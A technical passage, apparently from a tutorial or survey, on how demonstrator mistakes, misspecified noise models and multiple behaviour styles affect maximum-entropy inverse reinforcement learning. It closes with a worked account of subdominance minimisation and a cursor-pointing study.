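More data does not help if one movement in five still overshoots, because the estimate then settles at 24 to 1. Penalising large weights makes the estimate worse. When the weights are positive, the penalty raises the model's expected feature values above the demonstrations' averages, which the overshoot has already raised. Forbidding negative weights reduces the error but does not remove it. With four overshoots, this constraint sets the effort weight to zero, so effort no longer affects the best movement, which becomes −10.

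### Errors of size and errors of ratio

The overshoot increases the spread of the movements, which reduces the overall size of the learned weights. It also shifts the average movement, which changes the ratio between the weights.

If the demonstrations include an undershoot of −6 as well as the overshoot of −12, the average returns to −9 and the ratio to 9 to 1, but a + b falls further, to 0.16. Mistakes that balance in this way make the person look careless but don't distort the learned trade-off, so a planner would still choose −9.

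The size still affects prediction. With one overshoot, the fitted model gives the movements a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with 0.5 in the four good demonstrations. It therefore predicts the usual movements less sharply, even though four of the five demonstrations are unchanged.

The ratio can also be wrong when the size looks normal. For the person who thinks the target is 8 units away instead of 10, the learned ratio is about 2.6 to 1. But if their movements still have a variance of 0.25, a + b is still 2, so the researcher sees a careful demonstrator and no sign of the false belief.

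With many features, a small shift Δf̄ in the demonstrated averages changes the weights by approximately

Δw = −C⁻¹Δf̄

where C is the covariance matrix of the feature counts under the model. The ratios survive only if Δw is proportional to w, which happens when the mistakes shift the averages in the same direction as extra Boltzmann noise would. The inverse also means that weights are most fragile on features, or combinations of features, that hardly vary. A modest shift in such an average requires a large change in the weights.

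### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the noise model

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the pattern of mistakes cannot be learned from the same data as the costs without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all its biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

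Take the commuter who uses the ring road every day. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The commuter dislikes turns and plans well.
- The commuter's preferences are exactly the opposite, and the commuter always picks the worst option by those preferences.
- The commuter has no preferences and would take the ring road whatever the reward.

Watching the commuter in other cities doesn't reveal which preferences they have, because reversing both the preferences and the planner leaves the predicted behaviour the same in every environment. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward can be identified from two environments, but their proof assumes that the noise model is known.

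Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy a researcher chooses without knowing the reward, some reward function makes that policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the planner and the reward requires only two extra minus signs, so the opposite preferences are about as simple as the true ones. The explanation without preferences is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little beyond a description of the behaviour. A believable account of a person is probably longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with examples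 but do not prove it.

The conclusion depends on how much the researcher is willing to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann say that inference requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, and that observing behaviour cannot supply them. The Boltzmann noise model is one such assumption, and it rules out a commuter who always picks the worst option because it makes lower-cost routes more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so people must share some normative assumptions. The theorem leaves open whether a small set of more realistic assumptions would be enough.

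### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Every practical noise model is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the weights. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that knew the demonstrator's type of irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann noise. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise did much more harm than the differences between types of irrationality. In one example, the demonstrator looked no more than four steps ahead and went to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice was evidence that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

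Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a pessimistic and an optimistic result. They measured the error in the noise model by KL divergence, the average difference between the actual log-probability of the person's actions and the log-probability the model predicts.

The pessimistic result applies when actions are continuous, as in the one-step example. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as we like but whose true weights are far from the inferred ones, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs a demonstrator who is unusually likely to take exactly the recorded actions. The spikes in probability at those actions are so narrow that they barely change the overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider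 such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

The optimistic result limits the expected squared error in the weights to

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the person and the model

Here c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves downwards as the weights change. If this curvature holds for both the person and the model, improving the noise model lowers the upper bound on the error in the weights.

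Accidents can break this condition. Suppose one movement in five ends at −12 regardless of the person's weights. The probability of −12 is then almost constant over a wide range of weights, so its logarithm has almost no curvature and the guarantee doesn't apply.

The guarantee can also be very loose. For a person who discounts the future differently from the model, Hong and colleagues limit the KL divergence to

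2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* is the person's own. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, this limit is 800. The formula shows that a smaller bias gives a smaller limit, but a divergence of 800 is far too large to be reassuring.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In simulated grids, a demonstrator could stop at a small nearby reward or risk passing lava to reach a larger one, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, a small divergence from the model led to a small error in the inferred reward.

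Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then used mixtures of near-optimal play and this imitation as the noise model. The error in the inferred reward fell as the mixture came closer to the human play. These results come from a real, one-sided human bias, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, so there was no ratio between weights for an error to distort.

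### The worst case for preferences

In a later and more pessimistic paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by the squared distance between weights. Multiplying every weight by ten produces a large distance without changing any preference, while reversing the signs of tiny weights reverses every preference but produces only a small distance. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that ignores scale and reward shaping. It is zero when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and can be as high as 1.

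By this measure, no noise model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is safe against small changes in the observed behaviour. This includes the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models. For example, with the three routes that have 0, 1 and 2 extra turns, a driver with a weight of 0.01 per turn averages 0.993 extra turns, and one with a weight of −0.01 averages 1.007. The difference is about one turn in 75 trips, and an error that small in the record can reverse the inferred preference.

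The sign reverses in this example because the driver seems almost indifferent, so the theorem is less worrying for a driver with a clear preference. Acting on the wrong sign does little harm if the driver really is indifferent, but it may do a lot if the driver cares about turns and chooses very carelessly. We can't tell from the record which is the case.

Skalse and Abate also prove that any mistake in the discount factor or in the model of how actions change the world, however small, can cause an error of at least 0.5, which they describe as very large. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.95 and the researcher assumes 0.96. Reward shaping based on 0.95 does not affect the person's behaviour, but under 0.96 it leaves a remainder of 0.01 times an arbitrary number for each state. Those numbers can be as large as we like, so the remainder can be too.

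The proof therefore relies on allowing almost any reward function. A cost with a few weights on fixed features usually can't represent such large shaping terms, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. The restriction helps only if the remaining rewards include the person's true reward.

In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate studied which mistakes leave the inferred optimum unchanged. They considered the action-based Boltzmann model, which accounts only for the best way to continue after each action. They found that the reward inferred with this model has the right optimal behaviour as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Mistakes don't have to become exponentially rarer as their cost increases.

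The causal-entropy model has no such general guarantee. It can give a high probability to a poor action that leaves many ways to continue, so the most common action may not be the best. It is guaranteed to recover the correct ranking of policies only if the model's sole error is in the weight on entropy, which sets the noise level.

Even the more forgiving result requires a reward flexible enough to reproduce whatever the person does. The one-step model has only two weights and can produce only Gaussian curves, so it can't fit both a cluster around −9 and a separate group of accidents at −12. Instead, the accidents shift the whole curve towards −12.

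### When the errors stay small

Assuming the wrong noise level is the mistake that harms planning least, because it only rescales the weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this and extends the analysis to a demonstrator who acts as if their reward were slightly different from the true one. In that case, planning with the learned reward in a new environment does about as well as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual estimation error. The result does not cover perfectly consistent demonstrators, because the method needs some randomness to identify the reward.

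Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can recover a demonstrator's true cost weights only if their behavior reflects those weights. If someone consistently acts as if the ratio between two weights were 24 to 1 when their true ratio is 9 to 1, the method will learn 24 to 1.

Accidents distort the ratio little if they are both rare and limited in size, but large ones can distort it even when they are rare. In the one-step example, if one movement in 100 is an overshoot of −12 and the rest have their usual average and variance, the ratio is 9.3 to 1 and a + b is 1.49. If that movement is −40 instead, the ratio is 13.5 to 1 and a + b is only 0.05.

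People who are still learning a task need separate treatment because their mistakes change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers learners whose average loss relative to the best policy approaches zero. This condition alone does not guarantee that a researcher can recover all of a learner's preferences, because the learner may reveal nothing about how one poor action compares with another. If the learner follows the Boltzmann model, the researcher can bound the error in the inferred reward based on how often the learner visits each state. Hong and colleagues also simulated partly trained players in Lunar Lander and found that the reward error stayed small when the players' behaviour was close to the assumed model.

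*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the noise model is wrong, the reward implied by the model is still well defined but may not be the person's own. It is the reward that would explain the observed behaviour if the noise model were true. The feature-matching guarantee also still holds, because it doesn't depend on the noise model. With one overshoot, the model still matches the average squared distance of 1.8 and the average squared effort of 93.8, even though its weights no longer describe the trade-off in the four good demonstrations.

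## Why the most likely trajectory can differ from the demonstrations

A model can match the demonstrations' average features even though its most likely trajectory does not. When one of the five demonstrations overshoots, the most likely trajectory stops 0.4 units from the target, a squared distance of 0.16, while the average squared distance in the demonstrations is 1.8.

The word "mode" can be confusing here because statisticians use it for the peak of a distribution, while robotics researchers also use it for a style of behaviour, such as passing an obstacle on the left. Under deterministic dynamics, the peak is the trajectory with the lowest learned cost. The peak can have lower feature counts than the average demonstration, and when demonstrators have several styles, it can fall between those styles.

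### The peak leaves out the scatter

The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. If the movements have average ū and variance v, then

E[(10 + u)²] = (10 + ū)² + v

E[u²] = ū² + v

The most likely movement is ū, so its features lack the variance:

| | Squared distance | Squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five demonstrations | 1.80 | 93.80 |
| Most likely movement, −9.6 | 0.16 | 92.16 |
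| Difference (the variance) | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The same thing happens at every step of a longer linear-quadratic task. The most likely trajectory follows the average path, so its total for each squared feature that varies is lower than the model's average.

Over many steps, the most likely trajectory becomes very atypical. With one control and deterministic dynamics, scatter adds an average of half a unit of learned cost at each step. Over 100 steps, a sampled trajectory's cost therefore averages 50 units above that of the most likely trajectory, with a standard deviation of about 7. Fewer than one sample in 100,000 comes within 25 units of the most likely trajectory's cost. Similarly, if a driver goes straight on at each of 20 junctions with probability 0.9, the most likely route has no turns, but the driver takes it on only 12% of trips and makes two turns on average.

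Whether the gap matters depends on the purpose. A robot gains by leaving out the scatter, because the peak costs less than the average demonstration. Someone who uses the peak to predict how much squared distance people will leave gets an answer 11 times too small. (Ziebart and colleagues also measured a gap between the peak and the demonstrations on human cursor movements.)

Some researchers leave out the variance while fitting the weights. *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) approximates the expected features in the gradient by those of the most likely trajectory, which are much easier to compute. In the one-step example, the exact gradient is zero at the fitted weights, but this shortcut gives −1.64 for both weights, so the next update lowers them. Further updates shrink the weights towards zero because the shortcut only reduces the difference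 between the demonstrations' average cost and the lowest possible cost, and that difference is zero when the weights are zero. The weights shrink slowly when the demonstrations vary little.

### Two styles and a peak that nobody chose

Suppose half the demonstrators make a movement of −9 and the other half a movement of −3. The average is −6 and the variance is 9, so the fit gives

a/(a + b) = 0.6 and a + b = 1/18

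Fitting both groups together gives weights of a = 0.033 and b = 0.022, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Fitting them separately, with a little scatter in each group, gives a ratio of 9 to 1 for the first and 3 to 7 for the second. The most likely movement under the combined fit is −6, which nobody chose. The model also treats the disagreement between the groups as carelessness, so it predicts movements with a standard deviation of 3.

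If the groups' costs really are quadratic, −6 is a reasonable compromise. With weights that add up to 1, each group's cost is 9 higher at −6 than at its own movement, and 36 higher at the other group's movement. A machine that doesn't know which group it is serving therefore does better on average by choosing −6 than by copying one of the groups at random.

Averaging the two styles is a problem when something stands between them. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury et al., 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who sometimes steers left of an obstacle and sometimes right. An imitator that averages these two paths hits the obstacle.

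*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in a surgical robot trained to grasp tissue from demonstrations in two styles. A policy that averaged the styles never succeeded, while one that had collapsed to a single style during training succeeded 85% of the time. These policies used behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring a cost, but the averaging has the same cause.

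Such clear-cut styles may be uncommon in standard tests. Datres and colleagues estimated that five widely used simulation benchmarks average 1.0 to 1.2 distinct styles per situation, and a simple averaging policy remained competitive on them. Records pooled from many people with different priorities could be more varied.

Drivers with different styles of choosing routes can get exactly the same fit. Suppose one driver's four trips have 0, 1, 0 and 1 extra turns, and another's have 0, 0, 0 and 2. Both average half a turn, so both get the weight from the original three-route example, 0.834, and the same predictions, even though the first driver never took the two-turn route and the second never took the one-turn route. Comparing likelihoods doesn't distinguish the drivers either, because the average log-probability is −0.90 for both records.

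### Why the fit keeps only the averages

Maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence. If q is the distribution of the demonstrations and p is the model, this divergence is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(ξ) ln(q(ξ)/p(ξ))

Only the part containing ln p depends on the weights. For a maximum-entropy model, that part equals

w·f̄ + ln Z(w)

This expression depends on the demonstrations only through their average features f̄, so any two sets of demonstrations with the same averages lead to the same weights. Osa and colleagues call this a moment projection and note that every algorithm that matches average features performs one. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) defines maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as the minimisation of this divergence.

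The forward divergence, D(q‖p), is very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the demonstrators do, but it does not directly penalise probability placed on things they never do. Minimising it therefore tends to produce a model that covers every style and whatever lies between them. The reverse divergence, D(p‖q), has the opposite tendency.

This covering does harm in the linear-quadratic form because the policy is a single Gaussian, which can't have a separate peak for each style. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works out the best single Gaussian for data with two peaks. Under the forward divergence, it has the overall mean and total variance of the data, while under the reverse divergence it concentrates on one of the peaks.

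To put numbers on this, suppose the movements within each style have a variance of 0.25:

| Model | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Both styles (average −6, variance 9.25) | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| One style (average −9, variance 0.25) | 35.3 | 0.7 |

Ke and colleagues argue for minimising the reverse divergence when copying any one style is enough. In one of their tests, an expert picks actions a and b equally often and never picks c. The learner can always pick a, always pick b, or use a mixed policy that picks a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. With ε = 0.1, the mixed policy picks c 80% of the time, but its forward divergence is 1.6, whereas always picking a has an infinite forward divergence. Minimising the reverse divergence selects one of the pure policies. They found the same pattern on a small grid with an undesirable square in the middle.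 Their larger simulated tasks used demonstrations with a single style, so their evidence on demonstrations with several styles comes only from these toy problems.

Minimising the reverse divergence gives up feature matching. In the two-style example, a model that settles on −9 has an expected squared effort of 81.25, while the demonstrations average 45.25. The learner is therefore no longer guaranteed to do as well as the average demonstration whatever the weights. The style it adopts can also depend on where training starts. Calculating the reverse divergence requires the probability of the demonstrators' actions, which the researcher doesn't know. In 2018, Osa and colleagues knew of no imitation method that minimised it exactly.

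Adversarial methods avoid this last problem by training a classifier to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrations, and then training the imitator to produce behaviour that the classifier misclassifies as demonstrations. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) describes two well-known adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL, as more likely than behavioural cloning to settle on one style. But Ke and colleagues found in small tests that the divergence GAIL minimises still favoured the in-between policy.

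AIRL was introduced as a form of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) instead derives it from the reverse divergence, and points out that the two gradients agree only when training has finished and the imitator matches the demonstrations perfectly, which a single Gaussian can never do with two styles. *f-IRL* (2020) argues that AIRL does not truly minimise the reverse divergence over states and actions either, because it uses a special kind of classifier. Knowing that a method is described as "maximum entropy" is therefore not enough to tell how it will handle two styles.

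The choice between covering all good options and committing to one also arises in model predictive control and language modelling. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that a controller has to execute a single sequence of actions, so it may not need to represent every good option, and that committing to one can prevent dangerous hesitation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrated answers minimises the forward divergence, but that settling on one style can be better when the aim is to imitate some aspects of the answers and discard others.

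### Sampling instead of running the peak

The simplest reply is that the researcher should sample actions from the learned policy instead of executing the most likely trajectory. In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the policy that matches the demonstrations' average features is stochastic, so an imitator is guaranteed to match them only if it samples from that policy. Sampling restores the missing variance and brings the average squared distance back to 1.8.

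Sampling also brings back the demonstrators' mistakes. Under the original weights, sampled movements have an average cost of 22, the same as the average over the four good demonstrations and the overshoot, while the most likely trajectory has a cost of 18.72. Sampling is therefore suitable for forecasting what people will do or simulating other road users, but it is a poor way to control a robot whose teachers made errors.

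Sampling doesn't recover the two styles either. The model fitted to −9 and −3 is a wide curve around −6, so only 16% of sampled movements land within half a unit of either style, and 60% land between them. An imitator that samples will still often hit an obstacle in the middle.

### Adding features that separate the styles

If two styles have the same average features, the researcher can add a feature whose average differs between them. For the two drivers, the square of the number of extra turns works, because it averages 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. But each driver never uses one of the three routes, so the weights grow without limit unless the researcher penalises large weights.

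In the movement example, the researcher could add the fourth power of u + 6 to the cost. If there is a little scatter within each style, the fitted distribution then has two peaks, one near −9 and one near −3. But the cost is no longer quadratic, so the policy is not Gaussian and the matrix recursion no longer applies. The new weight is also hard to interpret as something people care about, because it is there to create a dip in the distribution at −6, a number the researcher found by looking at the data.

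It is better to use the reason for the difference as a feature, if the researcher can observe it. For example, if people make the smaller movement when they are tired, letting the weights depend on tiredness would give 9 to 1 for rested people and 3 to 7 for tired ones. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) applies this approach to automated driving. It argues that a single reward function for all demonstrations does not scale, because the right reward depends on the driving situation.

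Weights that vary with the situation don't help when two people want different things in what looks like the same situation, so mixture methods infer a hidden style for each demonstration. These weights also require more data, since fewer demonstrations cover each situation.

### Using a neural network for the cost

A neural network can represent a cost with several low points, so in principle it can give each style its own probability peak without hand-designed features. The objective is still the forward divergence, but with a flexible enough cost, the model can cover both styles without assigning high probability to the trajectories between them.

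In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained such costs on a real robot. Z is then too hard to compute exactly, so they estimated it from trajectories the robot tried, and alternated between improving the cost and improving the controller. A person guided the robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. In one task, pouring almonds from one cup into another, the robot never succeeded with a simpler cost that was quadratic in its state and camera features. With a neural cost, the controller learned alongside it succeeded 84.7% of the time.

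The controller was still linear with Gaussian noise, as in the linear-quadratic form, so the robot could not have switched between two very different ways of pouring even if the cost had allowed both. The experiment shows that a flexible cost can help with a hard task, but it did not test demonstrations in several styles.

The learned cost was also less useful on its own. When Finn and colleagues discarded the controller and used the finished cost to train a new one to pour almonds into cups at new positions, it succeeded only 34% of the time. They say that learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally on complex tasks, and suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost. That is reasonable if the goal is to perform the task, but not if it is to learn the demonstrator's trade-offs.

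Even the learned costs that worked needed extra assumptions, because a flexible network can fit the same demonstrations with many different costs. Finn and colleagues penalised costs that changed at an uneven rate along a trajectory, and costs that did not fall steadily during a demonstration. The second penalty suits a task that ends at a goal, such as putting a plate in a rack, but would make less sense for one without a final state, such as hovering a helicopter.

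A more flexible policy can represent several styles but may still produce actions that belong to none of them. Datres and colleagues tested neural policies on two simulated navigation tasks with 16 styles each. The policies covered nearly all the styles but reached the goal only 37 to 52% of the time. These policies use a smooth function to turn random noise into actions, so they also produce actions that fall between styles. In one of the policies they examined closely, about half of the noise values between neighbouring styles led to invalid paths.

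## Subdominance and the cursor-pointing experiment

A trajectory that Pareto-dominates a demonstration costs no more than the demonstration under any non-negative weights, so a researcher who can find one needs neither the weights behind the demonstration nor a model of the person's mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues built a learning method on this fact in their 2022 paper. The method looks for behaviour that does better than individual demonstrations on every feature, rather than matching the demonstrations' average. They compared it with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on recordings of people moving a computer cursor. This comparison is the main direct test of how poor demonstrations affect the older method.

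Behaviour is called γ-superhuman if it dominates at least a share γ of demonstrations. "Superhuman" here means only that the behaviour is no worse than those demonstrations on any feature the researcher chose.

Often no trajectory dominates every demonstration. In a talk about the paper, Ziebart and colleagues point out that the set of dominating trajectories shrinks as the researcher collects more demonstrations, and can become empty. For the commuter, no route dominates both the ring road and the back streets. The method therefore needs a measure of how far a trajectory falls short of dominating a demonstration.

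### Suboptimality and subdominance

Let ξ be the learned trajectory and ξ̃ a demonstration. The suboptimality of the demonstration is how much more it costs than the learned trajectory:

subopt_w(ξ̃, ξ) = Σₖ wₖ(fₖ(ξ̃) − fₖ(ξ))

A gain on one feature can cancel a loss on another. Subdominance counts only the features on which the learned trajectory is worse:

subdom_α(ξ, ξ̃) = Σₖ αₖ[fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)]₊

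Here [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and each αₖ is a non-negative number that sets how much feature k counts.

Suppose the learned route is the ring road, which takes 20 minutes and has two turns, and every w and α is 1. The table compares this route with three demonstrations, the last of which came from a driver who got lost. The weighted L1 distance is the sum of αₖ|fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)| over the features.

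| Demonstration | Minutes | Turns | Suboptimality | Subdominance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back streets | 16 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| River road | 22 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lost driver | 60 | 20 | 58 | 0 | 58 |

The lost driver has by far the largest suboptimality but no subdominance, because the ring road is better than the lost driver's route on both features. Maximum-entropy fitting minimises a form of suboptimality. Its loss, w·f̄ + ln Z(w), is the demonstrations' average cost minus the soft minimum of the cost over all trajectories, so all of the lost driver's extra minutes and turns add to the loss.

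In each row of the table, the L1 distance equals the suboptimality plus twice the subdominance. To prove this in general, take one feature and write x = fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃). Then

|x| = −x + 2[x]₊

If x is positive, the right-hand side is −x + 2x = x. Otherwise it is −x, which is again |x|. Multiplying by αₖ and adding up the features gives

Σₖ αₖ|fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)| = subopt_α(ξ̃, ξ) + 2 subdom_α(ξ, ξ̃)

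(The last line of the published proof has the two trajectories in the wrong order, but the theorem as stated is right.)

Ziebart and colleagues use this result to justify their loss. Demonstrations of varying quality are bound to be suboptimal, so a learner shouldn't get worse to remove this suboptimality. Taking the suboptimality out of the distance leaves only the subdominance. The argument is convincing if the aim is to perform well, but it doesn't apply to prediction, because a forecaster has to allow for drivers who get lost.

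Subdominance is also the most by which the learned trajectory's cost to a person could exceed that of their own demonstration, if all we know about their weights is that each lies between 0 and αₖ. For the driver on the back streets, the worst case is a weight of 1 on minutes and 0 on turns, which makes the ring road's cost 4 higher than that of the back streets.

### The margin and the support demonstrations

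In training, the learned trajectory has to beat each demonstration by a margin. The penalty for feature k becomes

[αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)) + 1]₊

This is a hinge loss. It is zero only when the learned trajectory is better by at least 1/αₖ, and otherwise it rises linearly with the shortfall. A larger αₖ makes the margin narrower and the penalty for missing it steeper.

The margin makes the learned trajectory more likely to beat new demonstrations as well as the recorded ones. It also rules out the trivial solution in which every weight is zero, because setting αₖ to zero now adds 1 to the subdominance for each demonstration instead of 0. Each demonstration that the learned trajectory fails to dominate adds at least 1, so the average subdominance is at least the share of such demonstrations.

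A support demonstration is one that the learned trajectory does not beat by the full margin. Other demonstrations do not affect the fit. The name comes from the support vectors in support vector machines.

For example, suppose the learned route takes 20 minutes and the recorded trips took 18, 19, 21, 24, 30 and 60 minutes. The method sets αₖ to minimize the total penalty. Ignoring a small extra penalty on α, we can find this value by starting with the shortest trip and adding longer ones until their average reaches 20 minutes. The averages are 18, 18.5, 19.3 and 20.5, so the fourth trip, at 24 minutes, sets the margin at 4 minutes, which makes αₖ 0.25. The penalties are 1.5, 1.25 and 0.75 for the first three trips and zero for the rest.

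If the longest trip had taken 600 minutes instead of 60, none of these numbers would change. But the average trip time, which feature matching uses as its target, would rise from 28.7 to 118.7 minutes.

An outlier that looks too good, however, can make the method much less sensitive to a feature. Suppose a GPS fault makes the 18-minute trip look like 5 minutes. The average now reaches 20 only when all six trips are included, so the margin grows to 40 minutes and αₖ falls to 0.025, making the method ten times less sensitive to time. Ziebart and colleagues expect noise to make demonstrations look worse more often than better. In their cursor data, cleaned recordings dominated the raw ones because stray readings add to the sums of squared distances and speeds.

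### The four-step update

The method still learns cost weights w, but only to pick out a trajectory. It writes ξ*(w) for the trajectory of lowest cost and looks for the w and α that minimise the average subdominance of ξ*(w), plus a penalty on the squares of the α values. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute ξ*(w) for the current weights, using an ordinary optimal controller or planner.
2. For each feature, find the support demonstrations.
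3. For each support demonstration, multiply αₖ by exp(η(fₖ(ξ̃) − fₖ(ξ*) − λαₖ)), where η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from the penalty, this raises αₖ if the learned trajectory beats the demonstration on that feature and lowers it otherwise.
4. For the same demonstration, multiply wₖ by exp(ηαₖ).

A feature with many support demonstrations and a high αₖ gains weight fastest, so the next trajectory does better on it. Weights never decrease in step 4, but only their ratios affect which trajectory has the lowest cost.

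Step 4 is a shortcut because the exact gradient also depends on how each feature count of ξ*(w) changes with every weight. The researcher can work out these changes analytically or estimate them by changing the weights slightly. The shortcut also works where the best trajectory jumps from one route to another and the exact gradient doesn't exist.

Multiplying by an exponential keeps every weight positive, so the researcher must know which direction is worse for each feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game. In that game, the learner tries to beat the average of the demonstrations, and a poor demonstration makes the average easier to beat. Subdominance instead compares the learned trajectory with each demonstration separately.

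Unlike maximum-entropy weights, these weights don't define a probability for each trajectory, so they can't be used to predict how often a person will take the back streets. And since each demonstrator may have different weights, the learned ones may not describe any one person's trade-offs.

The method needs demonstrations that leave room for improvement on every feature at once. In the one-step example, where a person starts 10 units from a target, no other movement dominates −8.5 or −9.5, because going further takes more effort and stopping earlier leaves the person farther from the target. With two demonstrations at each of these values and an overshoot of −12, total subdominance is lowest just past −9.5 (again leaving aside the penalty on α). Both that movement and the maximum-entropy peak at −9.6 dominate only the overshoot. Movements with many steps leave more room for improvement,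 since a wobble or a late start can add to several features and a smooth movement can avoid it.

### How many new demonstrations the behaviour should dominate

The number of support demonstrations gives a bound on performance with new data. If N demonstrations come independently from the same population, then on average over training sets

γ ≥ 1 − (number of support demonstrations)/N

With 40 support demonstrations out of 200, the learned trajectory should dominate at least 80% of new demonstrations on average.

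The proof relies on leaving out one demonstration at a time, training on the rest and checking whether the learned trajectory dominates the one left out. If the one left out isn't a support demonstration, the learned trajectory stays the same and still dominates it. Only support demonstrations can cause failures, so the failure rate is at most their share of all demonstrations.

This bound applies to a version that takes the largest penalty over the features. The cursor study added the penalties instead, which gives a separate guarantee for each feature. These guarantees are weaker when combined. For example, if each of six features is no worse than in 95% of new demonstrations, the trajectory might dominate only 70% of them.

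In the appendix to their 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues add a condition that the 2022 theorem does not state. The achievable feature counts must form a convex set, meaning any blend of two achievable results is also achievable. Three fixed routes, for instance, do not meet this condition. Without it, the objective can have several low points, and removing a demonstration that seemed irrelevant might lead the learner to a different one.

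A second bound uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the subdominance over the training demonstrations. If μ is below 1, then

γ ≥ 1 − 1/N − (1 − 1/N²) × σ²/(1 − μ)²

For 100 demonstrations with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this gives 85%.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove that minimising subdominance finds the trajectory that dominates the largest share of demonstrations, given unlimited data and the freedom to rescale each feature by any increasing function. Maximum margin planning lacks this guarantee because it can assign every option zero cost when none has a majority.

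### Twenty people and a cursor

Earlier studies of demonstrations of varying quality had mostly generated them by computer. For the cursor study, 20 people without motor impairments each performed 300 pointing tasks. In each task, they moved the cursor to a circle with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, placed at random at least 200 pixels from the starting point. The software recorded the cursor's position 100 times a second.

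The researchers cleaned the recordings by removing repeated positions at the start and end, when the cursor was still, and single readings that jumped far away and back. In three recordings of one task, the cursor briefly appeared in a corner of the screen. The cleaned recordings still varied widely. Some people made one smooth movement, others made a coarse movement and then a correction, and outliers in both position and time were common.

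They then randomly split the tasks into 200 for training and 100 for testing, which gives 4,000 training movements and 2,000 test movements. The same people performed the training and test tasks.

Both methods used the linear-quadratic form from the 2012 cursor study, with fewer features. One axis ran from the start to the target and the other at right angles to it. The six features were the sums over time of squared position, squared velocity and squared acceleration along each axis, with the target at zero. The researchers ran the maximum-entropy method as its lowest-cost trajectory, so they compared the peak of its distribution, not samples from it. The subdominance method used ratios of feature counts instead of differences:

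[αₖ(fₖ(ξ)/fₖ(ξ̃) − 1) + 1]₊

With αₖ = 5, for example, the penalty disappears once the demonstration's count is at least 1.25 times the learned one. Long movements have much larger totals than short ones, so if the comparison were made in absolute terms, the few support demonstrations from long tasks would have had too much influence on the weights.

### What the two methods learned

The trajectory learned by minimising subdominance dominated 78% of the test demonstrations, and the maximum-entropy trajectory dominated 50%.

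These figures are lower bounds on how often each trajectory would satisfy the demonstrators, because a trajectory that doesn't dominate a demonstration may still have a lower cost under that demonstrator's own weights.

The two methods learned quite different weights. Maximum entropy weighted sideways position, velocity and acceleration to match how much people strayed from the line. The subdominance method had little to learn about these features, because any small positive weight keeps the best trajectory close to the line, where it beats every demonstration. Along the line, maximum entropy put a large weight on squared acceleration. The subdominance method put very little there and mainly learned the trade-off between squared distance and squared velocity, since a movement that beats a demonstration on velocity usually beats it on acceleration too.

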